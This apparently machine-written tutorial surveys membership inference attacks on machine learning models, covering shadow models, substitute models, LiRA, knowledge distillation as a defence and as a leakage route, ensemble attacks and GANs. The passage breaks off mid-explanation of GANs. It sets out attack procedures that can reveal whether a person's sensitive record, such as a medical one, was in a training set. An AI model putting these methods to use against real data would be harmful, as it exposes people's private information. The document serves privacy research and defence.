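# Membership inference with substitute models: attacks that need only data like the training set

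## What does the attacker have, and what is the attacker trying to find out?

In membership inference, an attacker tries to work out whether a particular record was in the training set of a machine learning model, called the target model. Records in the training set are members, and all others are non-members. The idea came from genetics. Hu, Salcic and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning*, credit it to Homer and colleagues, who showed that published statistics about a collection of genomes could reveal whether one person's genome was in it. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, applied the idea to classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes and remain the usual target.

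Other attacks also extract information from a trained model, and *Inference Attacks* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) sorts them by what the attacker wants. The attacker tries to reconstruct training data in model inversion, fill in a missing fact about a person in attribute inference, and duplicate the model itself in model extraction. In membership inference, the attacker already has the record and wants to find out whether the model's developer trained on it.

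Revealing that someone's record was in the training set can do harm when everyone in the set shares something private. Shokri and colleagues gave the example of a model that calculates medicine doses for patients with a certain disease. Everyone in its training set has the disease, so an attacker who can show that a patient's record is a member learns the patient's diagnosis. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) makes the same point with HIV and cancer. It adds that membership in a data set from an addiction treatment programme is sensitive even if nothing in the record itself is. Most experiments use public collections of pictures, where membership harms nobody, so that other researchers can repeat them and compare the results.

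### The membership game

Researchers usually state the problem as a game between a challenger, who trains the model, and the attacker. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) gives the following version.

1. The challenger draws a training set from some distribution of data and trains a model on it.
2. The challenger tosses a coin. On heads, the challenger picks a record at random from the training set. On tails, the challenger draws a fresh record from the same distribution.
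3. The challenger sends the record and its correct label to the attacker.
4. The attacker may query the model and may draw more data from the distribution, and then answers "member" or "non-member".

An attacker who guesses blindly is right half the time. Members and non-members come from the same distribution, so the record alone doesn't reveal whether it was in the training set, and the attacker can do better than half only by using the model. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) proved this for a slightly different game, in which the fresh record may by chance be one of the training records.

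In practice an attacker will want to test many records. *Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) therefore replaces the single record with a query set. The challenger mixes some training records with fresh ones and gives the attacker the whole set, and the attacker returns the records that look like members. *Imitative Membership Inference Attack* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same game.

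### What the attacker can reach

In this field, "knowledge of training data" means, as Hu and colleagues define it, that the attacker knows the distribution the training data came from and can obtain other records from it, but does not hold the training records. For the dosing model, the attacker could have records of other patients with the same disease. The attacker uses these records, called auxiliary data, mainly to train local models that can be inspected freely. Carlini and colleagues tested whether the attacker does worse when the auxiliary data and the training set have no records in common, and found no difference on a large image collection.

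Auxiliary data alone cannot reveal which records were in the target model's training set, so the attacker must also be able to send inputs to the model and read its outputs. This is called black-box access. An attacker with white-box access can also read the model's internal parameters. How much a black-box attacker learns from a query depends on the form of the output.

A classifier first computes a raw score for each class. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax then turns them into probabilities that add up to one. For logits z₁, …, z_K, the probability of class i is

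p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

With three classes and logits of 4, 2 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the logits contain slightly more information than the probabilities. Some methods divide the logits by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. At a temperature of 4, the same logits give much more even probabilities of 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186.

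The other variable is whether the attacker knows the target's architecture (the model's type and layout). The table lists the combinations.

| The target returns | In the example | Attacker knows the architecture | Attacker does not know it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | 4, 2, 0 | Can build local models of the same design and compare raw scores | Must guess a design, but can still compare raw scores |
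| Probabilities | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 | The usual assumption in research | Must guess a design, or use the same commercial training service as the target's owner |
| Label only | "first class" | Learns only which class came first | The least access of all |

Shokri and colleagues measured how the attack's accuracy changes when the target returns less information. Against a 100-class model of shopping habits that returned all its probabilities, the attack correctly identified 92% of records as members or non-members, where guessing would give 50%. Returning only the three highest probabilities made no difference, but returning only the label cut accuracy to 66%. The attack still did better than guessing because the target put members and non-members into different wrong classes.

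### How to score an attack

Most attacks score each record and label it a member if the score passes a threshold. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members correctly labeled as members. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members wrongly labeled as members. A stricter threshold lowers both rates.

Du and colleagues trained a ResNet50, a common type of image classifier, on 10,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They tested their attack on those 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members. At an FPR of 0.1%, the attack had a TPR of 3.42%, which means it found 342 of the 10,000 members and wrongly flagged 10 non-members. Random guessing at the same FPR would have found about 10 members. When the target returned logits instead of probabilities, the attack found only three more members.

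Other measures describe the same outcome very differently:

- Balanced accuracy is the share of correct answers when members and non-members are equally numerous. Here it is 51.7%, barely better than a coin toss. Du and colleagues report 61.08% for this attack, which must come from a looser threshold with far more false accusations.
- Membership advantage, which Yeom and colleagues introduced, is TPR minus FPR. Here it is 3.32 percentage points.
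- Precision is the share of accusations that are correct, here 342 out of 352, or 97%. Recall is another name for TPR.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here about 0.07. An attacker who accuses everybody gets 0.67.
- AUC is the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR for every possible threshold. It equals the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5.

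All of these are in regular use, and Niu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, include them in a benchmark for comparing attacks. Carlini and colleagues argued that privacy attacks should not be judged by averages. They imagined one attack that identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses about the rest, and another that is right 50.05% of the time about everyone. The two have the same balanced accuracy, but only the first can expose anyone. When they tested a simple attack on one of their models, its balanced accuracy was 60%, but of the 1% of records it ranked as most likely to be members, only 48% were. AUC has a similar flaw, because much of the area comes from false positive rates too high for any attacker to tolerate. Carlini and colleagues recommended reporting TPR at a low FPR, such as 0.1%, and this is now the main measure in the field.

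This measure also has limits. With 10,000 non-members, an FPR of 0.001% allows 0.1 false accusations, which in a single run means none, so the result depends on the one non-member with the highest score. The measure doesn't account for how rare members are. If the 10,000 members were mixed with 90,000 non-members, the same attack would make 90 false accusations and its precision would fall to 79%. Jebreel and colleagues call for correcting for this rarity, arguing that a training set is usually a small part of the population.

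### Where the signal comes from

During training, a model learns some patterns that are specific to its training records, so it does better on them than on new data. This is overfitting, and its usual measure is the generalization gap, which is accuracy on the training data minus accuracy on new data. The ResNet50 in the example classified 99.7% of its training pictures correctly and 90.4% of new ones, a gap of 9.3 points.

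In the simplest attack, Yeom and colleagues compute the target's loss on a record and call the record a member if the loss is below a threshold. The loss is low when the target gives a high probability to the correct class.

Shokri and colleagues found that wider gaps between training and test accuracy went with stronger attacks. They trained models of shopping habits through Google's prediction service, changing only the number of classes. With two classes, the gap was 1.5 points and the attack's precision was 50.5%, which is about chance. With 100 classes, the gap was 34 points and precision was 93.5%.

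The gap is still an unreliable guide to how much any one model leaks. In the same study, a model from Amazon's service had a wider gap than Google's but leaked less. Carlini and colleagues found that one image classifier was 100 times more vulnerable than another with the same gap, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Yeom and colleagues proved that overfitting is sufficient for membership inference but not necessary. Their proof that it isn't necessary uses a malicious training procedure that hides membership information in a model that otherwise generalizes well, so it is weak evidence about ordinary training, and the measurements are a better reason for caution. The gap is an average over all records, so a model can have a small gap while fitting a few unusual records very closely.

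### Shadow training

An attacker needs examples to learn how a model's output differs between members and non-members of its training set, but has no list of the target model's members. Shokri and colleagues solved this problem by training models whose members they knew, which they called shadow models. The method has five steps.

1. Draw a training set and a separate test set of the same size from the auxiliary data for each shadow model. The authors used between 10 and 100 shadow models, depending on the data.
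2. Train each shadow model on its training set with the true labels. Use the target's architecture and training algorithm or, if these are secret, the same commercial service.
3. Query each shadow model with its own training set and mark the outputs "in". Query it with its test set and mark those outputs "out".
4. Train an attack classifier to tell "in" outputs from "out" outputs, with a separate one for each class, because a model's probabilities look different from class to class.
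5. Query the target with the record in question and give its output to the attack classifier for that record's class.

The attack relies on similar models trained on similar data behaving in similar ways, so that a difference learned on the shadow models carries over to the target. This held for the 100-class shopping model, where the attack found 99.4% of members at a precision of 93.5%, which means it wrongly labelled roughly 7% of non-members as members. The attacker did not need real auxiliary data. With artificial records, produced by searching for inputs that the target classified confidently, precision was 89.6%, but the attack found only about half of the members.

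Later results were less favorable to the method. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019) notes that a plain threshold on the target's confidence is nearly as accurate as the trained attack classifier. Shokri and colleagues had tested their attack on heavily overfitted models, including a CIFAR-10 classifier that was right only 60% of the time on new pictures. Carlini and colleagues repeated the attack on one that was right 92% of the time. Its balanced accuracy was 59.6%, but its true-positive rate was only 0.3% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At those rates, an attacker testing 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members would correctly identify 30 members and wrongly flag 10 non-members.

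Shadow training as Shokri and colleagues ran it is a non-adaptive, or offline, attack, in which the attacker trains all local models before learning which records to test. Those records are then very unlikely to be in the auxiliary data, so every local model is an out-model for them, meaning a model trained without them. In an adaptive, or online, attack, the attacker trains local models after receiving the records. The attacker can then include a record in the training sets of some models and leave it out of others, which provides both in-models and out-models to compare. However, the attacker must train new models for every new batch of records.

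Two estimates of how much worse the non-adaptive attacker performs differ widely. Both use the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), devised by Carlini and colleagues, which compares the target's confidence on a record with that of many shadow models. Carlini and colleagues found that, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the non-adaptive version's true-positive rate was at most 20% lower than the adaptive version's. When Du and colleagues ran LiRA on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, the true-positive rate was 18.03% in the adaptive setting and 2.71% in the non-adaptive one. They also gave the two attackers different pools of data, so when the shadow models were trained may not explain the whole difference.

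Shadow models usually work best when the attacker knows the target's architecture. *GLiRA* (Galichin, Pautov and colleagues, 2024) reports results for the non-adaptive LiRA against a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100. The TPR at 0.1% FPR was 9.13% with shadow models of the same design and 6.62% with VGG16, an older and different design. On CIFAR-10, however, the mismatched models did slightly better (3.18% against 2.30%). Carlini and colleagues saw only a small drop, from 5% to 4%, when they attacked a ResNet-34 with shadow models from the same family.

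A more basic weakness is that shadow training does not use the target's outputs. The attacker can query the target as often as the service allows, but trains the shadow models the same way for every target of the same kind. Du and colleagues call this "target-agnostic" and say it is why the method needs so much computing. Shadow models differ from one another by chance, and the attacker needs many of them to average out the differences. At full strength, LiRA uses 256 shadow models, which take about six days to train on one high-end graphics processor for CIFAR-10. A substitute model is a local model that the attacker trains to reproduce the target's outputs on the auxiliary data, so that it resembles this particular target more closely than a shadow model would.

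## Why can a model trained on other data reveal who was in the training set?

A substitute model is trained on the attacker's auxiliary data, which contains none of the records in the target model's training set. It can learn about those records only from the target's answers to the attacker's queries, and those queries are about other records. Whether this is a problem depends on how the attacker uses the substitute.

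### Three uses of a substitute

An attacker can use the substitute as a stand-in for the target. If the substitute is confident about a record's label, the attacker concludes that the target trained on that record:

`member if substitute(x)[y] > threshold`

Here x is the record, y is its label, and substitute(x)[y] is the probability that the substitute assigns to that label. The attacker never has to send the record to the target. Li and Zhang's transfer attack, designed for targets that return only a label, works this way. Such an attack works only if the target's answers carry information about its members into the substitute.

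The substitute can also supply labelled examples, as shadow models do in shadow training. The attacker knows which auxiliary records the substitute trained on, and teaches an attack classifier to tell them from the rest:

`attack = fit("in": substitute(used), "out": substitute(unused)); member if attack(target(x)) = "in"`

The substitute model must treat its own training records differently from new ones in the same way that the target does, but it needs no information about the target's members.

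A substitute can also serve as a baseline. The target may be confident about a record simply because the record is easy, so the attacker uses the substitute to estimate how the target would have answered without training on it:

`member if target(x)[y] - substitute(x)[y] > threshold`

LiRA compares the target model with shadow models, which serve as a baseline. A good baseline matches the target in everything except the effect of the record. Any information about members that reaches the substitute therefore makes it a worse baseline, even though it also makes it a more faithful copy of the target. This is one reason a more faithful copy may not strengthen every attack.

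### How a record changes the answers to other queries

Training a neural network on one record adjusts parameters that the network uses for every input, so its answers to similar inputs change too. Most records agree with similar records, so their effects are hard to tell apart. But a mislabelled or unusual record can have an effect that no other record would have.

A toy classifier makes the route visible. Each record is a single number, and there are two classes, A and B. The training set has class A records at 0, 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6. The record in question is at 3, in the middle of the A records, but someone has mislabelled it B. The target classifies an input by a weighted vote of its training records, and a record's weight falls to a quarter with each unit of distance. The probability of B at input q is therefore

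p_B(q) = (sum of 4^(−distance) over B records) / (sum of 4^(−distance) over all records).

The attacker has auxiliary records at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5, and sends them to the target.

| Input | Target's probability of B if the mislabelled record is a member | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 5.5 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 1.5 and 4.5 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2.5 and 3.5 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 3 (not queried) | 0.60 | 0 |

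The attacker builds a substitute that uses the same voting rule on the six auxiliary records, with the target's probabilities as their labels. At 3, the substitute gives B a probability of 0.31 if the mislabelled record is a member and 0 if it is not. About half of the signal remains, although the attacker never queried the target with the record or trained the substitute on it. A shadow model trained on the same six inputs with their true labels would return 0 in both cases.

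Small changes to the example weaken or remove the signal. Without the two closest auxiliary records, the substitute's probability of B falls to 0.08. If the target returned only labels, all six answers would be "A" and the substitute would learn nothing about the outlier. If the record at 3 had its correct label, its presence would not change any answer. The example also shows that the substitute is a weaker baseline than a shadow model, since the gap between target and substitute at 3 is 0.29, while the gap with a shadow model would have been 0.60.

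Long, Bindschaedler and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models*, found the same effect in real classifiers whose generalization gaps were about one percentage point or less. They trained a set of out-models, then updated a copy of each with the record in question. They searched for other inputs on which adding the record nearly always raised the probability of the record's class. They sent only those inputs to the target and checked whether it gave that class an unusually high probability compared with the out-models.

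One experiment compared direct queries, which use the record itself, with indirect queries, which don't. It tested one record from each of three data sets against 100 target models, half of them trained with the record. For a census record, direct queries identified none of the 50 models trained on it at the strictest threshold, while indirect queries identified seven and wrongly flagged none of the others. For a handwritten digit, direct queries identified all 50 models and indirect queries identified one. For a record of breast cancer cells, indirect queries identified none at the strictest threshold. With only one record per data set, these results show that indirect leakage can happen but not how common it is.

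The informative inputs did not have to look like the record. In the cancer data, they were 6 to 19.3 units from it, in a space whose opposite corners are about 28 units apart. So "nearby" has to mean that the model treats two inputs alike, which may not be visible in their raw values.

Stronger evidence comes from an attack on SELENA, a defence that prevents the final model from learning a record's original label directly. Tang, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Membership Inference Attacks by Self-Distillation Through a Novel Ensemble Architecture*, train several models on overlapping parts of the training set, relabel each record using only the models that did not train on it, and train the final model on the new labels. A wrong label should disappear in this process, since no model trained on it contributes to the record's new label.

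Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, tested SELENA with mislabelled CIFAR-10 pictures. LiRA found 13.8% of them at a false positive rate of 0.1%, about twice the rate for correctly labelled pictures. The researchers then gave each mislabelled picture a duplicate, which was in the training set half of the time. The true positive rate rose to 52.7%, so the attack nearly always succeeded when the duplicate was present. Models that had seen the wrong label repeated it when they labelled the duplicate, and the final model learned it from the duplicate's label.

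### Distillation as a defence

Distillation directly tests whether a copy inherits information about the members of the original model's training set. A teacher model trains on one data set, and a student model then trains on the teacher's outputs for other inputs. The teacher corresponds to the target, the student to the substitute, and the student's inputs to the auxiliary data. In distillation for privacy, the model's owner makes the student and publishes it while hiding the teacher, whereas an attacker makes the student to examine it.

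In *Membership Privacy for Machine Learning Models Through Knowledge Transfer*, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021) proposed distillation as a complete defence. The owner trains an unprotected model on the private data, uses it to label a separate reference set with probabilities, and trains a second model of the same design on that set. They argue that the second model never has access to the private records, so it cannot fit them more closely than it fits new data.

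They recognised that the teacher's answers could still carry information, and tried to limit it by choosing the reference inputs. Their analysis compares a teacher f, trained on all the private data, with a teacher f₋z, trained without record z. Under an assumption about how training selects parameters, the influence of z on the student s has an upper limit proportional to

Σ | KL(f(x), s(x)) − KL(f₋z(x), s(x)) |,

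where the sum runs over the reference inputs x and KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If removing z changes none of the teacher's answers, the sum is zero and the student reveals nothing about z. Retraining the teacher for every z would be impractical, so they approximate the change and conclude that it is small where the teacher's loss is small. The reference inputs have no labels from which to compute the loss. They therefore choose inputs on which the teacher's answers have low entropy, meaning that nearly all the probability is on one class.

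In the toy example, this rule would discard the inputs at 2.5 and 3.5, which carry most of the signal. Its last step is weak because the teacher may give a confident wrong answer to a near-copy of a mislabelled member, and the rule would keep that input. The rule also lowers the student's accuracy. When Shejwalkar and Houmansadr sorted reference records by entropy, the less certain ones produced students that were more accurate and easier to attack. An attacker building a stand-in could reverse the rule and query the inputs about which the target is least certain.

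They tested the defence against an attacker who already knew half the members and trained an attack classifier on them. The table gives results for the black-box version of the attack, where guessing would score 50%. Purchase-100 is the shopping data that Shokri and colleagues used, and Texas-100 contains hospital records.

| Data and model | Attack accuracy, undefended | Attack accuracy, distilled | Test accuracy, undefended | Test accuracy, distilled |
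|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100 | 76.8% | 55.1% | 76.0% | 74.1% |
| Texas-100 | 82.2% | 55.4% | 48.7% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 91.3% | 55.6% | 36.8% | 35.7% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-12 | 71.8% | 53.0% | 65.2% | 63.1% |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 77.5% | 50.6% | 67.5% | 65.0% |

Distillation removed most of the attacker's advantage and lowered accuracy only slightly. These figures are averages over many records, however, so a few records could still have been badly exposed.

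### Attacks on distilled students

Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, looked at individual records instead. They used four data sets and kept the teacher's records separate from the student's:

- CIFAR-10, with 30,000 pictures for the teacher and 14,725 for the student, after they had removed 5,275 duplicates
- Purchase-100 and Texas-100, with 20,000 records for each model
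- WikiText-103, a collection of text, with 500,000 records for the teacher and the remainder for the student

Their two attacks are adaptive and build on LiRA. For each record, LiRA fits one bell curve to the logits that in-models give the correct class and another to those from out-models, then computes how much more likely the target's logit is under the first curve than under the second. In "Transfer LiRA", the attacker takes the curves from shadow teachers and applies them to the real student. In "End-to-End LiRA", the attacker also distils each shadow teacher into a shadow student and takes the curves from the students. This version requires the student's training inputs, which an attacker who builds a substitute already has.

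On average, the students leaked less than their teachers, but many records were almost as exposed in the student as in the teacher. For one CIFAR-10 record in twenty, End-to-End LiRA lost fewer than 8 percentage points of accuracy when it attacked the student instead of the teacher. The corresponding figures were 5 points for Purchase-100 and 4 for Texas-100. A small drop can mean that the teacher barely exposed the record in the first place. It is worrying when the record was easy to identify from the teacher and remained so from the student, and the experiments found such records on each data set. Records that were more exposed in the teacher also tended to be more exposed in the student.

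To find out how the information got through, Jagielski and colleagues designed an attack that never queries any model with the record it is testing. It uses only the teacher's answers to the student's training inputs:

1. Train shadow teachers with and without the record. They used 4,000.
2. For every student input, compare the logits that the two groups give to the *record's* class, which need not be the input's own class.
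3. Keep the ten inputs on which the two groups differ most.
4. Multiply the likelihood ratios for those ten inputs to get a single score.

One of the records was a picture of a red parrot, labelled "bird". The attack determined with 73% accuracy whether the parrot was a member, using the teacher's answers to ten other pictures. Only two of the ten showed birds. The other eight had similar red colours, and training on the parrot had made the teacher rate them as slightly more bird-like. The accuracy was 78% and 74% for two pictures of yellow vehicles.

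Those cases were selected. Over CIFAR-10 as a whole, the attack had a TPR of only 0.1% at an FPR of 0.01%, though this is ten times better than guessing. With both the choice of class in step 2 and the selection in step 3 removed, it did no better than chance. In their cancer experiment, Long and colleagues had already used randomly generated inputs to avoid querying the record or inputs derived from it, though Jagielski and colleagues believed that no earlier attack had worked this way.

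Attacking the student worked better than attacking the teacher's answers directly, even though the student is computed from those answers and so cannot contain more information about the teacher's members than they do. The best possible attack on a student therefore can never beat the best possible attack on its teacher, but practical attacks fall short of the best possible one. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that training the student combines weak signs of membership from many answers and makes them easier to detect. If so, a substitute model could help even an attacker who has kept all of the target's answers.

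They also varied the conditions:

- **Similarity.** They put the duplicates back into CIFAR-10, so that some of the teacher's pictures had near-copies in the student's set. The attack that uses only the teacher's answers became clearly stronger on those pictures. An attacker who builds a substitute chooses its inputs and could include near-copies on purpose, although querying the target with the record itself would then be simpler.
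- **Poisoning.** Adding mislabelled data to the teacher's training set made other records easier to identify, both from the teacher and from its answers to the student's inputs. Poisoned and unpoisoned records followed the same relationship between the two. This requires an attacker who can tamper with the training set, which is more than black-box access allows.
- **Temperature.** Lowering the distillation temperature from 4 to 0.1 cut the TPR at 0.1% FPR to roughly a quarter. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr had found the opposite, with attack accuracy on a CIFAR-100 model falling from 57.4% to 51.7% as the temperature rose from 2 to 8. But test accuracy also fell, from 37.3% to 12.3%, and a student that has learned so little from its teacher has little to leak.

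### Do the two results conflict?

The two studies mostly do not conflict. Both found that distillation reduces leakage on average. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr did not report results for individual records or at low false positive rates, so their measurements cannot rule out the exposed records that Jagielski and colleagues found. The later study does contradict the earlier argument that a student model is safe because it never sees the private data. But it did not fully test the earlier defence, because it used ordinary distillation without selecting inputs by entropy.

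An attack's success rate on a single picture can be far higher than its average over the data set. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 models trained on CIFAR-10 without any defence to measure the TPR separately for each picture, at an FPR of 0.1%. LiRA found about 4% of members over the whole data set, but its TPR for the most exposed picture was 99.9%. The most exposed pictures were mislabelled, ambiguous or odd, such as a boat on land.

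They also tested a form of distillation in which the student trains only on artificial images. On average over all pictures, this looked like the most private of the five defences they studied. But when they inserted 500 mislabelled pictures into the private data and attacked only those, LiRA found 72.2% of them at an FPR of 0.1%, making this defence the second worst of the five. The artificial images passed on the influence of the wrong labels even though they included none of the mislabelled pictures. A black-box attacker could not copy this method exactly, because the program that generates the images relies on the teacher's internal statistics.

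We should therefore expect a stand-in to expose a few unusual records and reveal little about the others. Language models may be an exception. In *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*, Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) split a collection of written instructions and responses into halves, fine-tuned teachers on one half, and distilled them into smaller students using the other. Attacks on the students to find the teachers' members had AUCs between 0.64 and 0.83, depending on the distillation method, so even the average leakage was well above chance. The students also reproduced, word for word, 11.35% of the samples that the teacher had memorised. The teachers themselves were very leaky, with the best attacks on them reaching AUCs between 0.93 and 0.98, and a better-protected teacher would pass on less.

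### Records used in the distillation itself

A student may also reveal its own training records, which matters to an attacker who wants labelled examples. If a substitute's outputs on the auxiliary records it trained on are much like its outputs on other records, they are poor examples of how a model responds to members. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr found little difference, with attacks on the reference set achieving accuracies between 50.5% and 53.9%. Jagielski and colleagues found a larger difference using LiRA. On CIFAR-10, even an attacker who had to train replacement teachers achieved a TPR of up to 1% at an FPR of 0.1%.

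Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026), in *Leaky Students*, studied this kind of leakage in on-policy distillation, a newer method for training language models. The student writes its own response to a prompt, and at each step the teacher supplies a probability for every possible next token (a word or word fragment). The student learns to match these probabilities. In the version they tested, the teacher also sees a reference answer that the student does not. A record is a prompt together with its reference answer. The attacker has both and wants to know whether the record was used in this distillation. The attack does not try to identify the teacher's own training data.

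The attacker distils eight students, called out-models, from the target student's teacher, using other records. The attacker has the target student write eight new responses and compares its probability for each token with the out-models' probabilities. The attack gives little weight to a token unless the target student assigns it a higher probability than *every* out-model does. In one experiment, only 7% of tokens met this condition, which explains why averaging over whole responses had hidden the signal.

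Across 15 students trained on mathematics, medical questions or programming, the attack had a mean AUC of 0.875. The best existing attack on each student averaged 0.614, or 0.826 when Lu and colleagues let the existing attacks use the newly written responses too. At an FPR of 1%, the new attack's TPR ranged from 20.7% to 74.0%. The attack still worked when the student returned only text, but less well, with AUCs from 0.66 to 0.85. Training made four to eight passes over the records, and a single pass might leave a weaker trace.

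Here the out-models serve as a baseline, and the results show how effective such a baseline can be when the attacker can repeat the target's training procedure. The results are weaker evidence that information passes through a teacher's answers, because the student saw its members' prompts during training and the attack may be detecting those prompts rather than the hidden reference answers. When Lu and colleagues withheld the reference answer while generating responses from one mathematics student, the AUC fell only from 0.916 to 0.880.

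## How were the first mimics built, with sets of classifiers and with GANs?

In most of the distillation experiments, the same researchers trained both the teacher and the student. An outside attacker has a harder job, because the target's owner may keep its design, training method and even general type secret. The researchers who devised early attacks dealt with this in several ways, and they used the word "mimic" loosely. For example, *ML-Leaks* (Salem, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes a shadow model as mimicking the target, although the shadow model trains on true labels and never receives the target's answers.

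### A mimic for social media models

In *SocInf*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019) built their attack around a mimic. They targeted models that analyse social media data, including some that detect abnormal behaviour or mental illness. Researchers who train such models often publish only an interface that accepts a record and returns a prediction.

The attacker builds a mimic whose predictions are similar to the public model's. The attacker then looks at how the mimic's predictions differ between training data and test data, and uses these differences to decide whether a record was in the public model's training set. This is closest to using a substitute as a source of labelled examples.

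Liu and colleagues attacked three kinds of target: XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees; logistic regression, which gives each feature a fixed weight; and models trained on an online cloud platform. The attack averaged 73% accuracy and 84% precision. Its best accuracy was 83%, and its best precision was 91%.

If there were as many members as non-members, the two averages imply that the attack found about 57% of members and wrongly flagged about 11% of non-members. The best results imply about 73% and 7%, if both come from the same experiment. These false positive rates are roughly a hundred times the 0.1% at which researchers now usually compare attacks, and they don't show how many members the attack would find at that lower rate. The averages also don't separate the effect of imitation from the effect of having a local model, since an attacker who trained a similar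 model on the true labels might have done as well.

### Several kinds of classifier in one shadow model

An attacker who doesn't know the target model's type must guess one for the local model. Salem and colleagues studied how much a wrong guess matters, using a simplified form of shadow training. They trained one shadow model instead of many and kept only the three highest probabilities from each answer, sorted from high to low. Sorting hides which class each probability belongs to, so a single attack classifier can work for all classes.

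When both models were neural networks, differences in their design had little effect on the attack. With a shadow network of the same design, the attack on the 100-class shopping data, Purchase-100, had 89% precision and 86% recall. Halving the shadow network's batch size, hidden units and regularization lowered precision to 86% and recall to 83%. Doubling these settings instead lowered precision to 82% and recall to 80%.

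Shadow models did not work well when they were of a completely different type from the target model. Salem and colleagues, for example, used a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) as the shadow model for a neural network and described the results as "not very promising". This is probably because different types of classifier express confidence differently. A highest probability of 0.8 might be typical of members in one type and of non-members in another.

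Their solution, the combining attack, was to train one model of each likely type and pool the results. They trained a neural network, a random forest of 1,000 trees and a logistic regression on the same half of the auxiliary data, then queried all three with both halves. They trained a single attack classifier on the combined outputs, in which each auxiliary record appears three times.

Salem and colleagues tested the attack on Purchase-100 with three targets, one of each type. The last column can be calculated from the precision and recall because the test had equal numbers of members and non-members.

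| Target | Precision and recall, type known | Precision and recall, combining attack | Non-members wrongly flagged by the combining attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 86%, 86% | 88%, 85% | 12% |
| Logistic regression | 90%, 88% | 90%, 88% | 10% |
| Random forest | 100%, 100% | 94%, 93% | 6% |

The attack worked almost as well against the neural network and the logistic regression when the attacker didn't know the target model's type. Against the random forest, its performance dropped from perfect to good, presumably because the examples from the other two models blurred a boundary that was very sharp for forests.

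The combining attack assumes that the set includes the target's type, as it did for all three targets. The experiment therefore shows that the attacker doesn't need to know which of three types the target is, but it didn't test a target of a fourth type. An attacker can avoid this problem by using the same commercial training service as the target's owner. When Salem and colleagues trained both models through Google's service, the attack on Purchase-100 had 90% precision and 89% recall.

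None of the models in the set is trained on the target's outputs, so the set as a whole is a shadow model rather than a substitute. An attacker could build a substitute by training each type of classifier on the target's outputs and keeping the one whose predictions match the target's most often on new records.

*ML-Leaks* also reports results suggesting that the shadow model's resemblance to the target was not very important in these experiments. An attack on a CIFAR-100 picture classifier had a precision of 94% and a recall of 93% when its training examples came from a shadow model trained on newsgroup messages, and 95% for both when the shadow model was trained on CIFAR-100 pictures. Salem and colleagues also tried an attack with no local model, which classifies a record as a member if the target's highest probability is above a threshold. It had AUCs above 0.8 on several data sets and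 was only slightly worse overall than the attacks with shadow models.

These results reflect how much each target overfit. The CIFAR-100 classifier labeled only 22% of new pictures correctly, 78 points less than on its training pictures. Almost any rule that treats high confidence as a sign of membership will succeed against such a model, whatever the rule was learned from. On a set of census records, where the gap was 2 points, the attack's precision and recall were both around 50%. These experiments therefore cannot show whether closer imitation would help against a target that generalizes well.

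### Two other kinds of ensemble

The combining attack needs several models because they differ in type. Training more models of the same type only averages out chance differences. Salem and colleagues increased the number of shadow models from one to ten and found no significant improvement. Their attack learns one general rule for all records, and a single shadow model provides thousands of examples of it. LiRA needs many models because it estimates the normal range of confidence for each record separately.

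An attacker can also put the ensemble in the attack classifier, as Ullah, Aman and Sikdar do in *meMIA*. They train one ordinary shadow model and analyze its outputs with two networks. A plain neural network looks for differences in the sizes of the probabilities, and an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one item at a time, looks for differences in their order. A third network combines their extracted features and predicts whether the record is a member.

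Ullah and colleagues tested meMIA on seven data sets and reported accuracy of up to 94.6% and near-perfect recall. If these figures describe the same balanced test, the attack wrongly flagged about one non-member in ten. The extra networks may extract more information from the target's outputs, but they don't make the shadow model more like the target.

### Generative adversarial networks

A classifier assigns a label to a record, while a generative model produces new records that resemble its training data, such as pictures of people who do not exist. One type of generative model, the generative adversarial network (GAN), became common in membership inference, both as a target and as part of the attack.

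A GAN consists of two neural networks. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into a record G(z). The discriminator D takes a record x and returns D(x), the probability that x came from the training data and not from the generator. Training alternates between the two. One step adjusts the discriminator to separate the two sources better, and the next adjusts the generator so that the discriminator gives its records higher probabilities. Hayes, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *LOGAN*, give the standard objective:

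min over G, max over D of: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))].

The first average (E) is over the training records and the second is over the generator's records. Suppose the discriminator gives a typical training record a probability of 0.9 and a typical generated one 0.2. The sum is then log 0.9 + log 0.8, or about −0.33. If the generator improves until its records receive 0.6, the sum falls to about −1.02. Adjusting the discriminator next raises the sum again.

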